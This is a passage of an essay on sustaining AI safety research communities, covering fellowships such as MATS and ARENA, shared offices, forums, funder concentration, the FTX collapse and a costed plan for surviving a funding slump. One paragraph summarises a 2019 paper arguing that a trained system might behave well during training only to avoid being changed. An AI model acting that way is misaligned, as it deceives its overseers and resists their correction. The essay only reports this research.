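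Fellows work 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and whatever is holding the project up. For its largest group of fellows, MATS begins with a session run by the AI company Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows get about a week to try some of these before they state their preferences. They usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. They can then apply to stay for another six to twelve months, and about 80 percent of applicants succeed.

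MATS offers fellows in the January cohort $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. The stipend and computing for one technical fellow could therefore total about $67,000 over three months. By comparison, the whole 1986 summer school cost just under $30,000, or perhaps $90,000 in today's money.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations for 2025 that add up to about $20.9 million. Coefficient Giving and its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, gave about $20.0 million of this, or 96 percent. Some of the money may have been meant for later years, but even half of it would be several times what the CIFAR programme spent in a year.

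### What happens to the fellows afterwards

MATS has 631 alumni. It reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. A year earlier, it reported that 80 percent of those who had finished before 2025 worked in these fields. Either the 2025 graduates were less likely to find or want such work, or some older alumni had left. The fall is small, but it would be useful to know which explanation is right, because only the second would mean that the field is losing experienced people.

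Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is a partial check on MATS's figure by someone outside the program. Clay went through the online profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and found that about 80 percent were working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He could find only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and his data included some who were still fellows. His result is consistent with MATS's figure but doesn't confirm it.

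In 2025 MATS also asked its roughly 450 alumni how the programme had helped them. It heard from 123, and people with good careers were probably more likely to reply. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. This is true if one adds up the last three answers, though some people probably gave more than one of them.

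It is harder to know what these people would have done without MATS. Many were already strong researchers who wanted to work on AI safety, and 15 percent of the MATS alumni in Clay's data had done another fellowship first. Nobody seems to have compared the 1986 summer school's students with its rejected applicants, but MATS could still make that kind of comparison. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. In 2028 it could compare the share of them working in AI safety with the share among the 126 people who got offers.

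One cohort would not settle the matter. If 75 percent of both groups ended up in the field, chance alone would produce a difference with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/126 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.067,

so the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was real. With four cohorts of the same size, about 6.5 points would be enough. The people on the waiting list were also a little weaker in the mentors' eyes, and many will join a different fellowship, so the test would compare MATS with the next best option. That is still a more useful comparison than none, and MATS does not seem to have published one.

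### Shorter and cheaper training

Most programmes are much smaller than MATS. The table compares it with two that have published recent figures.

| Programme | Format | Latest size | Selection | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London | 120 fellows, summer 2026 | 5.7 percent of applicants got offers | $20.9 million in donations, 2025 |
| ARENA | Five weeks in London | 26 finishers, June 2026 | About 5 to 6 percent got offers | Grant of about $1 million, 2025 |
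| AI Safety Camp | Three months online, part-time | 27 projects, early 2026 | Applicants apply to join a project | $126,000 sought for the basic costs of the next edition |

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches people to program and test neural networks for safety research. Students work in pairs on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tests of language models, then do a short project of their own. Open Philanthropy, the source of most of MATS's money, also funded ARENA's 2025 grant (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*).

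Six participants in ARENA's June course had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety when it ended, but all six had received their offers before the five-week course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and ARENA attributes two of those applications directly to the course or the office where it took place. The organisers deserve credit for disclosing when the offers were made, since a bare count of jobs would have looked much better.

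The participants' learning is easier to attribute to the course, though the evidence is again their own ratings. On average, they rated their skill in reinforcement learning at 3 out of 10 before the course and 6 afterwards. They guessed that covering all the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks. One participant thought the course mattered less for its speed than for the structure and motivation it gave them to do the work at all. The same was probably true for many students in 1986.

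AI Safety Camp is for people who can't move to London or Berkeley for several weeks. Its eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026. Participants joined teams led by someone who already had a project in mind, and were expected to work about ten hours a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. The same page credits alumni with 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations, but doesn't give the total number of alumni for comparison.

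AI Safety Camp has always been short of money. The organisers ran the ninth edition, with 130 people in 26 projects, without funding and warned that they could not do so again. For the eleventh, they asked for at least $40,000, which, with about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would pay for 25 projects at about $2,400 each. A camp with stipends and 40 projects would have cost $300,000. When appealing for funds for the twelfth, they offered donors matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder. The camp also wants to develop projects aimed at slowing AI development, which AI companies would be unlikely to pay for.

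The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague is more like the connectionist schools, with lectures and discussions for students and researchers from many places. It started in 2018. Its most recent known meeting, in July 2025, lasted four days, which is long enough to meet people but too short to do much research.

### Shared offices

AI safety has shared offices where people from different organisations work side by side all year, the best known being Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). The connectionists had nothing quite like them. Constellation also runs a fellowship called Astra. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, says former MATS staff helped set up the fellowship in its present form.

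ARENA holds its courses at LISA, and participants rated the value of being there at 9.4 out of 10. Many said they learned most about the field over shared lunches and dinners, where they might sit next to someone who was hiring. Four complained that the office had become too crowded to concentrate in. Participants slept 40 minutes away, and several thought that living closer would have brought the group together more, as it probably did for the students who talked past midnight in a Pittsburgh dormitory in 1988.

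Shared offices suit people who already have a salary or a grant and can live in an expensive city. They may also make the field more dependent on two cities. An able student in Bangalore can't join the lunches at LISA but could join a project at AI Safety Camp, as some people in India have done.

### Conferences, forums and dialogues

The Alignment Workshops, organised by the non-profit FAR.AI, are the closest thing AI safety has to Snowbird. The organisers choose the guests, who come from companies, universities and governments. They often hold the workshop just before a large machine-learning conference, as they did in New Orleans in 2023, Vienna in 2024 and San Diego in 2025. The CIFAR group did the same with its deep learning afternoon in Vancouver, because it is easy to persuade people who are already travelling to a conference to arrive a day early.

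ILIAD is a gathering for the more mathematical side of AI safety, which first met in Berkeley in 2024 and again in 2025. Participants propose many of the sessions. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a broader and more public conference, attended by policy researchers, ethicists and computer scientists. It first took place in Paris in February 2025 and again in February 2026. Researchers also organise safety workshops at NeurIPS and ICML, but they have to compete for a place each year, and in 2026 NeurIPS accepted fewer than a quarter of all workshop proposals.

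AI safety researchers talk online largely on LessWrong, a public forum, and on the Alignment Forum, which the same organisation runs. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. The split between the two forums is much like the old one between comp.ai.neural-nets, where anyone could post, and the Connectionists list. The main difference is that readers vote on posts and comments, so a newcomer with a good idea has some chance of reaching the top of the page without knowing a moderator.

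The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023 to agree on statements about the worst risks from AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who met regularly in the CIFAR programme, have both taken part. The connectionists never had such a channel to Japan, where Fukushima and Amari were doing some of the best work. But the dialogues are for a few famous people and are meant to influence governments, so they do little to help a doctoral student in Beijing find a collaborator in Montreal.

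It is hard to say what any of these meetings achieve. Their organisers publish programmes and sometimes attendance figures, but apparently nothing like MATS's alumni data, and even that data doesn't settle what MATS achieves.

### Working for the companies

AI companies are much more involved in AI safety research than most companies were in neural-network research. AT&T supported Snowbird and employed LeCun, but of the twelve former summer school students whose careers are described earlier, he was the only one working for a company around 2000. Today Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI supply many of MATS's mentors. They also provide computing. MATS values OpenAI's 2026 gift of access to its products at $120,000 and a 2025 Google award at $100,000.

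Nobody seems to know what share of AI safety researchers work for these companies. In 2025 MATS said that more than 200 of its alumni worked at organisations that included all three companies, non-profits and the British government's AI Security Institute, but this total doesn't show the companies' share. Most of the people Clay counted as working in AI safety were at non-profits. He also estimated that about 4.5 percent of the alumni, or around 30 people, were at the leading AI companies but outside their safety teams.

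Those 30 people worry some readers because a course that teaches someone to train neural networks for safety research also teaches them to build more powerful models. ARENA therefore chooses applicants partly by how likely they are to go into safety work. But some of the 30 might have joined an AI company anyway, and a few may have ended up closer to safety work than they otherwise would have. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the fellowships increased or reduced the number of people on the companies' ordinary teams.

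Safety researchers at AI companies can study the newest models and sometimes change how their employer trains models, but the employer can reassign them or decide what they may publish. LeCun lost his engineers and patents at AT&T because of a decision about its telephone business. Pay also draws people to the companies. Coefficient Giving finds that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, more than it can pay.

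Hiring also depends heavily on personal knowledge of the candidate. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, employers learn far more from having worked with someone, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from interviews or even publications. They have few people to supervise new staff and need to avoid bad hires. Fellowships matter so much for careers because a mentor who has watched someone for three months can vouch for them. This reliance on personal knowledge also helps explain why a safety researcher can do without the conference papers that a young computer scientist needed around 2000, at least while safety organisations are hiring.

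### Mainstream conferences or separate venues

Safety researchers disagree about how much of their work should go through ordinary peer review, but in practice a fair amount does. Of the 106 MATS alumni whose survey answers MATS broke down by cohort, about 68 had published something since the programme, and about 35, or roughly half of those who had published, had a paper at a leading conference. The proportion is probably lower among alumni who did not answer the survey. Neural-network research was similarly mixed around 1990, when researchers might send a paper to NIPS, to the Neuroprose archive or to both.

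The best argument for mainstream conferences is that the people who build AI systems go to them. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) at NIPS. They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the system on the answers. Their motive was partly safety, but other machine-learning researchers could see at once that the method was useful. It later became a standard way to train chatbots. A post on a safety forum might eventually have had the same effect, but it would have had to reach the right readers first.

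Reviewers from outside the field are also less likely to share its assumptions. Forum voters have mostly read the same earlier posts, and they may reward an argument because it fits what they already believe. Even well-meaning forum users could easily form what Crane called a "school", a circle of disciples that shuts out criticism.

However, some of the most influential work in AI safety would have been a poor fit for a conference. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training could produce a system with its own goals, and that this system might behave well during training only to avoid being changed. The researchers had no experiment to report because no system was then known to do this. They put the paper online and discussed it at length on the Alignment Forum. A conference reviewer could fairly have complained that there was nothing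 to test. Years passed before others could study the idea in real models.

Conferences are slow, too. A paper sent to NeurIPS in May appears in December, by which time the companies may have replaced the model it describes. Safety papers can also suffer from a shortage of reviewers who know the subject, as neural-network papers did before 2007. This is more of a problem for theoretical work like that discussed at ILIAD than for experiments on language models, which thousands of reviewers now understand.

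Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates these kinds of work. Someone with an experiment loses little by posting it online immediately and also submitting it to a conference, and may get useful criticism from a person who doubts the whole subject. For a long argument about systems that don't exist yet, public comments from informed readers are probably better than three hurried reviews, if some of those readers are hostile. Harnad recruited critics in 1996, whereas safety forums rely mostly on critics who turn up by themselves, and people who think the subject is a waste of time have little reason to do so.

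## Which venues would keep AI safety research going in a slump

AI safety research is not in a slump in late 2026. Its biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $409 million in 2025 and plans to give $1 billion in 2026, though the $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). FAR.AI, the non-profit that organises the Alignment Workshops, announced over $30 million in new commitments (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Researchers and funders therefore still have time to prepare, and what they should prepare depends on what goes wrong.

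### Three kinds of slump

If AI progress itself stalled, AI companies would have less money for safety teams, and fellowships that borrow mentors and computing from them would suffer early. Workshops held alongside the big machine-learning conferences would also suffer early, because the conferences would shrink. Donors would probably lose money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give about $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving depends mainly on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Online forums would continue, perhaps with fewer readers.

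Alternatively, AI could keep improving while donors lose interest in safety. Stipends would end first, because a funder can decline to pay for the next cohort, and then offices would close as their leases ended. Conferences would stay busy. AI companies would still be hiring, so a young researcher who lost a stipend could easily end up making models more powerful.

AI safety funding could slump if very few people changed their minds. Coefficient Giving gave about 72 percent of the roughly $566 million that Manifund lists for 2025, although many of the figures are guesses and some grants may appear twice. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving with Tuna, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026. He and Tuna have dropped causes before. In *An update from Good Ventures*, their foundation announced that it was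 leaving several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. Even a cut that small could take away the whole budget of a group with no other funder.

Safety research could also lose credibility, for example if well-known researchers predicted a disaster by a certain year and it didn't happen. Conference reviewers and university hiring committees would probably lose interest first, much as NIPS reviewers lost interest in neural networks in the 1990s. Officials would be less likely to attend public conferences and policy meetings. Closed workshops and forums could survive on a few loyal donors, but the cold fusion conferences did too, so survival wouldn't show that the research was sound.

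Individual venues and funds can fail even in a boom. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it and explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* how they would hand out the remaining $3.7 million. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has paused its PhD fellowship.

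### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The closest thing to a test came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them worry about AI.

FTX's charitable Future Fund had opened only that February. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the fund's total grants at about $100 million, while Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, which summarises a news report, gives $132 million across 262 grants. Much of this was for causes other than AI safety, for which the fund had earmarked $30 million, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

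Recipients lost grants they were expecting and feared having to return money they already had. AI Safety Camp, the online programme, set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors claimed it. The following June, it froze a year's salary for three staff. One had to leave, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers, as they explained in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* reports that the agency, which gave technical support to small charities, lost its entire budget for the next year. Some researchers had to abandon their PhDs, according to Longterm Wiki.

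Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had no money in FTX and could help. It first paused most new grants in the affected areas for a month or two while it worked out what it could afford. It also invited applications from people the Future Fund had left without funding. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individuals among them change careers, and separate grants for organisations.

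Open Philanthropy turned down AI Safety Camp's request to replace the frozen money. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, thought the camp didn't fit the funder's programmes, and that his public criticism of its support for AI companies hadn't helped. The funder may simply have preferred other projects. Private donors rescued the camp. Ellen wrote on Manifund that they "got us out of a pickle", and the organisers later found money for the tenth edition and for back pay.

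Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021, and 500 to 600 people used it or visited. Lightcone closed the office in March 2023, at a time chosen to avoid disrupting MATS mentorships. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, explained that he had begun to doubt whether the community around AI safety was good for the world. The FTX scandal greatly strengthened his doubts, and he no longer wanted to help the community grow.

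Lightcone bought a Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference campus called Lighthaven. The Future Fund had been one of Lightcone's three largest donors, according to Pollock in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. In 2024 Habryka appealed for $3 million in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, and most of its earlier funders could no longer support it or expected to give less.

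These cases suggest that programmes with one main funder and no reserves were most at risk. They are a weaker guide to a long slump, because the collapse was sudden and the field was otherwise doing well. ChatGPT came out the same month, and public interest in AI soared. The emergency was obvious, another large funder was available, and the stranded researchers still had colleagues and wanted to continue. In a slow decline, programmes have no obvious moment to appeal for help, and the funders most likely to rescue them are probably cutting their own budgets.

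Savings are also less useful in a slow decline. Suppose a programme has a year's spending in reserve, keeps its spending constant and loses 10 percent of its remaining income each year. The shortfalls are 10, 19, 27, 34 and 41 percent of its annual budget, so the reserve runs out in the fifth year, but neural networks were out of favour for about a decade each time.

### What a set of venues would cost

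The rough budget below is based on published prices. In *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone quoted about $100 to $250 per person per day, and the budget uses the midpoint, $175. AI Safety Camp budgets $7,000 a month for each organiser.

Lightcone's old office cost $70,000 a month for rent, $35,000 a month for food and drink, and $5,000 a month for contractors. Staff time cost about another $75,000 a year. Roughly 100 people had more or less permanent access. Habryka and his colleague said the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be because they had wanted a flexible lease. For stipends, the budget uses the $12,500 that MATS offered in autumn 2026 (Ogar, 2026, *MATS Program Autumn 2026 ($12.5k stipend)*).

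| Venue | Based on published prices | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only workshop for 60 | $175 a day per person; $7,000 a month for an organiser | Three days; beds included in the venue price; $50 a day for food; $500 each for travel; two months of organising | $84,500 |
| Two-week school for 60 students | The same | 14 days; 15 unpaid teachers, each staying four days; the same food and travel costs; six months of organising in total | $282,000 |
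| Moderated list with an archive | $7,000 a month for a moderator; $2,000 for software | Quarter-time moderator; the same software costs as AI Safety Camp | $23,000 |
| Office for 50 | Half of Lightcone's monthly costs, after cutting the rent by a third; $75,000 for staff | Other costs fall in line with the number of users, but staff costs don't; no inflation since 2022 | $595,000 |
| Three-month stipends for 50 | $12,500 each; $58,000 to run the programme, as in AI Safety Camp's cheapest budget | One cohort a year; unpaid mentors; no housing, office or computing | $683,000 |
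| **Total** | | | **$1,667,500** |

The total is a little more than the CIFAR programme probably cost each year, and about 0.4 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Some of the estimates could be far off. The school would cost about $215,000 at Lighthaven's lowest prices and about $350,000 at its highest.

The size of the stipend matters most. AI Safety Camp pays $1,500 to each project leader and $1,000 to each team member, plus 9 percent in fees. At those rates, stipends for ten leaders and 40 team members would cost about $60,000 instead of $625,000. The organisers argued in *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* that $230,000 would support more than 150 people for three months. But $1,000 doesn't cover three months of living costs in London or Berkeley, so participants without savings need another job.

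The budget also leaves out researchers' salaries, the largest expense. If the 1,100 jobs counted in 2025 cost an average of $100,000 each, which is probably too low, the yearly bill would be $110 million, or 66 times the cost of all five venues. A single donor could keep the venues running but could not easily pay for the jobs as well. Universities paid the CIFAR programme's members, but many AI safety researchers work at non-profits that depend on the same few donors as the venues.

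### What would survive cuts of 50 and 90 percent

A 50 percent cut would leave $833,750, and a 90 percent cut would leave $166,750. The table shows one way to spend the $166,750.

| Venue | Full budget | After a 50 percent cut | After a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | $84,500 | $84,500 | $84,500 |
| School | $282,000 | $282,000 | $45,000, for a cheaper school every second year |
| List and archive | $23,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
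| Office | $595,000 | Closed | Closed |
| Stipends | $683,000 | $433,000, for 30 people | None |
| **Total** | **$1,667,500** | **$822,500** | **$152,500** |

The office is the first venue to cut because it costs about $11,900 a year per person, compared with $1,400 for a place at the workshop. It may also create fewer new partnerships than one would expect. Habryka's colleague Ben Pace thought that few new projects had come from collaborations in the Lightcone office, except between people who already had a long history together. ARENA's participants, who valued their London office highly, might disagree, but they were newcomers on a course. An office could be most useful to people new to the field, and there would be fewer of them in a slump.

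The cheaper school depends on a university lending its dormitories and teachers working unpaid, as at Carnegie Mellon in 1986. A school of that size would cost perhaps $90,000 today, or $45,000 a year if it were held every other year. If no university offered to host it, an online camp without stipends would cost $58,000 a year and still fit the budget. Students would get to know one another less well online, but people with jobs or children could take part.

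AI Safety Camp plans to make cuts in much the same order. It would first give up stipends, then its third organiser, whose $30,000 salary would allow it to run ten more projects. Two organisers working over video can keep a programme running for some time, though they may get tired of doing everything themselves.

### Paying for a slump in advance

Open Philanthropy had to plan for tighter funding after FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell. Karnofsky (2023), then one of its leaders, described its response in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. ("Longtermist" work aims to improve the far future, and here included AI safety.) Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funds, and worked out which they would still make with less money. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own spending clearly met the new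 standard, and another 30 percent met it under certain conditions.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranking with the announcement. Several organisations said in the comments that they would be happy for others to see how their grants had done, but one commenter worried that readers would treat the ranking as a league table. Warning organisations privately would avoid this problem. If MATS or AI Safety Camp knew that it would lose its grant in a 50 percent cut, it could look for other donors beforehand.

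Karnofsky also worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its money had to last for 20 to 50 years. If investments earn a return of r after inflation, a fund can last n years by spending this share of its starting value each year:

r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

With a 5 percent return, a fund could spend about 8 percent of its initial value each year for 20 years, or 5.5 percent for 50 years. The smallest version of the budget above, at $152,500 a year, would need about $1.9 million up front to last 20 years, or $2.8 million to last 50. This seems a cheap way to insure against a slump, since a donor could set up such a fund today for less than 0.5 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

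The fund would need to invest in assets that don't lose their value when AI companies do. It would also need trustees who could close a useless workshop but not spend the money on something fashionable. Most donors prefer to pay for research now, which is reasonable if they expect dangerous AI within five years. But donors who think it could take 20 years, or who aren't sure, have good reason to set aside a small part of their giving for the fund.

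More donors would help too. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, pools money from over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from the major AI companies or their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years for another fund. A loss of credibility could still hurt both funds, since it could put off many donors at once.

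### Which venues to protect first

Pace favoured a smaller, more selective group. He thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to get to know people than giving them desks for two and a half months, and he wanted to invest further only in the best of them. He also suggested an ongoing series of events and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

La Jolla and the CIFAR programme show that a small, invited group can get a lot done when its subject is unpopular. The main danger is that nobody new joins, so the group gets older and smaller. Choosing members is also difficult. Pace admitted that he had increasingly invited people because they were in good standing in the community, even when he didn't know of any great work they had done. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people.

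Staying active at the big conferences costs much less, and universities and companies often pay for the travel. This would work best if donors lost interest in safety but AI kept booming. Researchers could still publish experiments on language models, find jobs and review one another's work. Even 60 people writing six reviews a year could give 120 papers three reviews each. But if safety research lost credibility, its papers could go to hostile reviewers like those LeCun met, and long theoretical arguments would fare worst.

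One of the original aims of the 1986 summer school was to help students at isolated institutions, and AI Safety Camp does something similar today. The camp's money problems don't seem to have put applicants off. It received 229 applications to join teams in 2022, 219 in 2023 and 222 in 2024. Six former participants were working at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and two of them had co-founded it. One told the organisers that he knew of no other formal programme that could have brought him into the field in the same way. These are the best cases among the 251 people in the camp's first eight editions, but the record is impressive for such a cheap programme.

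In a slump, however, an isolated student may finish the training and find no job. Helping people already on ordinary doctoral programmes seems safer, because their universities pay them and they can leave with a degree that other employers value. Paying for travel to the school and a few visits to a supervisor elsewhere might be enough. Any larger promise should be fully funded at the start, because the students who lost their FTX grants had planned around money that never came.

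The written record may need protecting most urgently. Habryka says that most of the high-quality safety research on LessWrong was written for the site and appears nowhere else. The record also saves newcomers time. He estimates that in 2017, learning the basics of the field from public writing was impossible or took more than 200 hours, because so much depended on talking to a few researchers, and that by 2020 it took 20 or 30 hours. If Lightcone ran out of money and nobody had kept a good copy, the next generation might have to start almost from scratch.

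Keeping copies of the archive at two or three university libraries would cost little, and it would be wise to make them long before a slump. They should include code, data and failed experiments, since future students will want to know what didn't work. But an archive can't replace colleagues. Lightcone interviewed its users and found that a lack of collaborators and detailed feedback held them back more than any missing website feature.

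Saving the record and reviewing for conferences cost little enough to continue in any slump. It is harder to choose between supporting experienced researchers and supporting students. If donors had left but companies were still hiring, supporting students would make sense because they would find jobs more easily than in the other two kinds of slump. If the whole AI industry had stalled, the first priority would probably be to keep the people who still knew how to do the work. Even then, a small summer school every second year would be worth keeping, because the connectionists went twelve years without one in North America.

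### Objections to keeping the community together

Habryka and Pace's reasons for closing their office are also reasons to be wary of protecting the community in a slump. Many researchers had told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social scene and felt their ideas improved once they got away, though he wasn't sure the evidence supported this. Influential people had also told him they wanted him to delete posts instead of arguing with them. He admitted that some of his unhappiness might just be nostalgia for a smaller, less professional community.

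Some of these problems came with the boom. Pace complained about newcomers who wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice people, and they would be the first to leave in a slump. But those who stayed would depend more on one another and might find it harder to disagree. Organisers could reserve 20 of the workshop's 60 places for critics and people from neighbouring fields, at a cost of about $28,000. Charging those who can afford it might also help. Lighthaven charges for most things and hosts events for outside groups, and Habryka says this has made it less insular and reduced the flattery that came with free offices.

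A close group can also be wrong together, as the CIFAR researchers were about pre-training. Two groups that rarely met would be less likely to make the same mistake. If each independently had a 30 percent chance of settling on a bad approach, both would do so 9 percent of the time. Holding two workshops of 30 people instead of one of 60 would cost about $14,000 more, for a second set of organisers. The budget would just cover this even after the 90 percent cut. The two groups would miss some chances to help each other, but they could still read each other's papers.

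The hardest objection to answer is that some people ought to leave. If AI turned out to be much less dangerous than researchers had thought, good workshops could keep talented people on a pointless subject for years. More seriously, Habryka thought that people concerned about AI safety had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have sped up the technology they feared. Anyone who shares this view could reasonably welcome a smaller community.

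This is a good reason to make leaving easy. The budget above pays only for meetings and short stipends, so most people would need to earn a living elsewhere and could stop coming without losing their income. A funder could also pay for people to retrain, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX.

It would also matter which predictions had failed. A researcher who expected a disaster by 2030 could be wrong about the date and still be right that training can give a system harmful goals. Experiments on current models can test the second claim. If careful experiments kept failing to find the predicted behaviour, that would be a much better reason to leave the field than a missed date. People could write down now which results would change their minds, while they still have jobs and don't need to defend the field to keep their friends.
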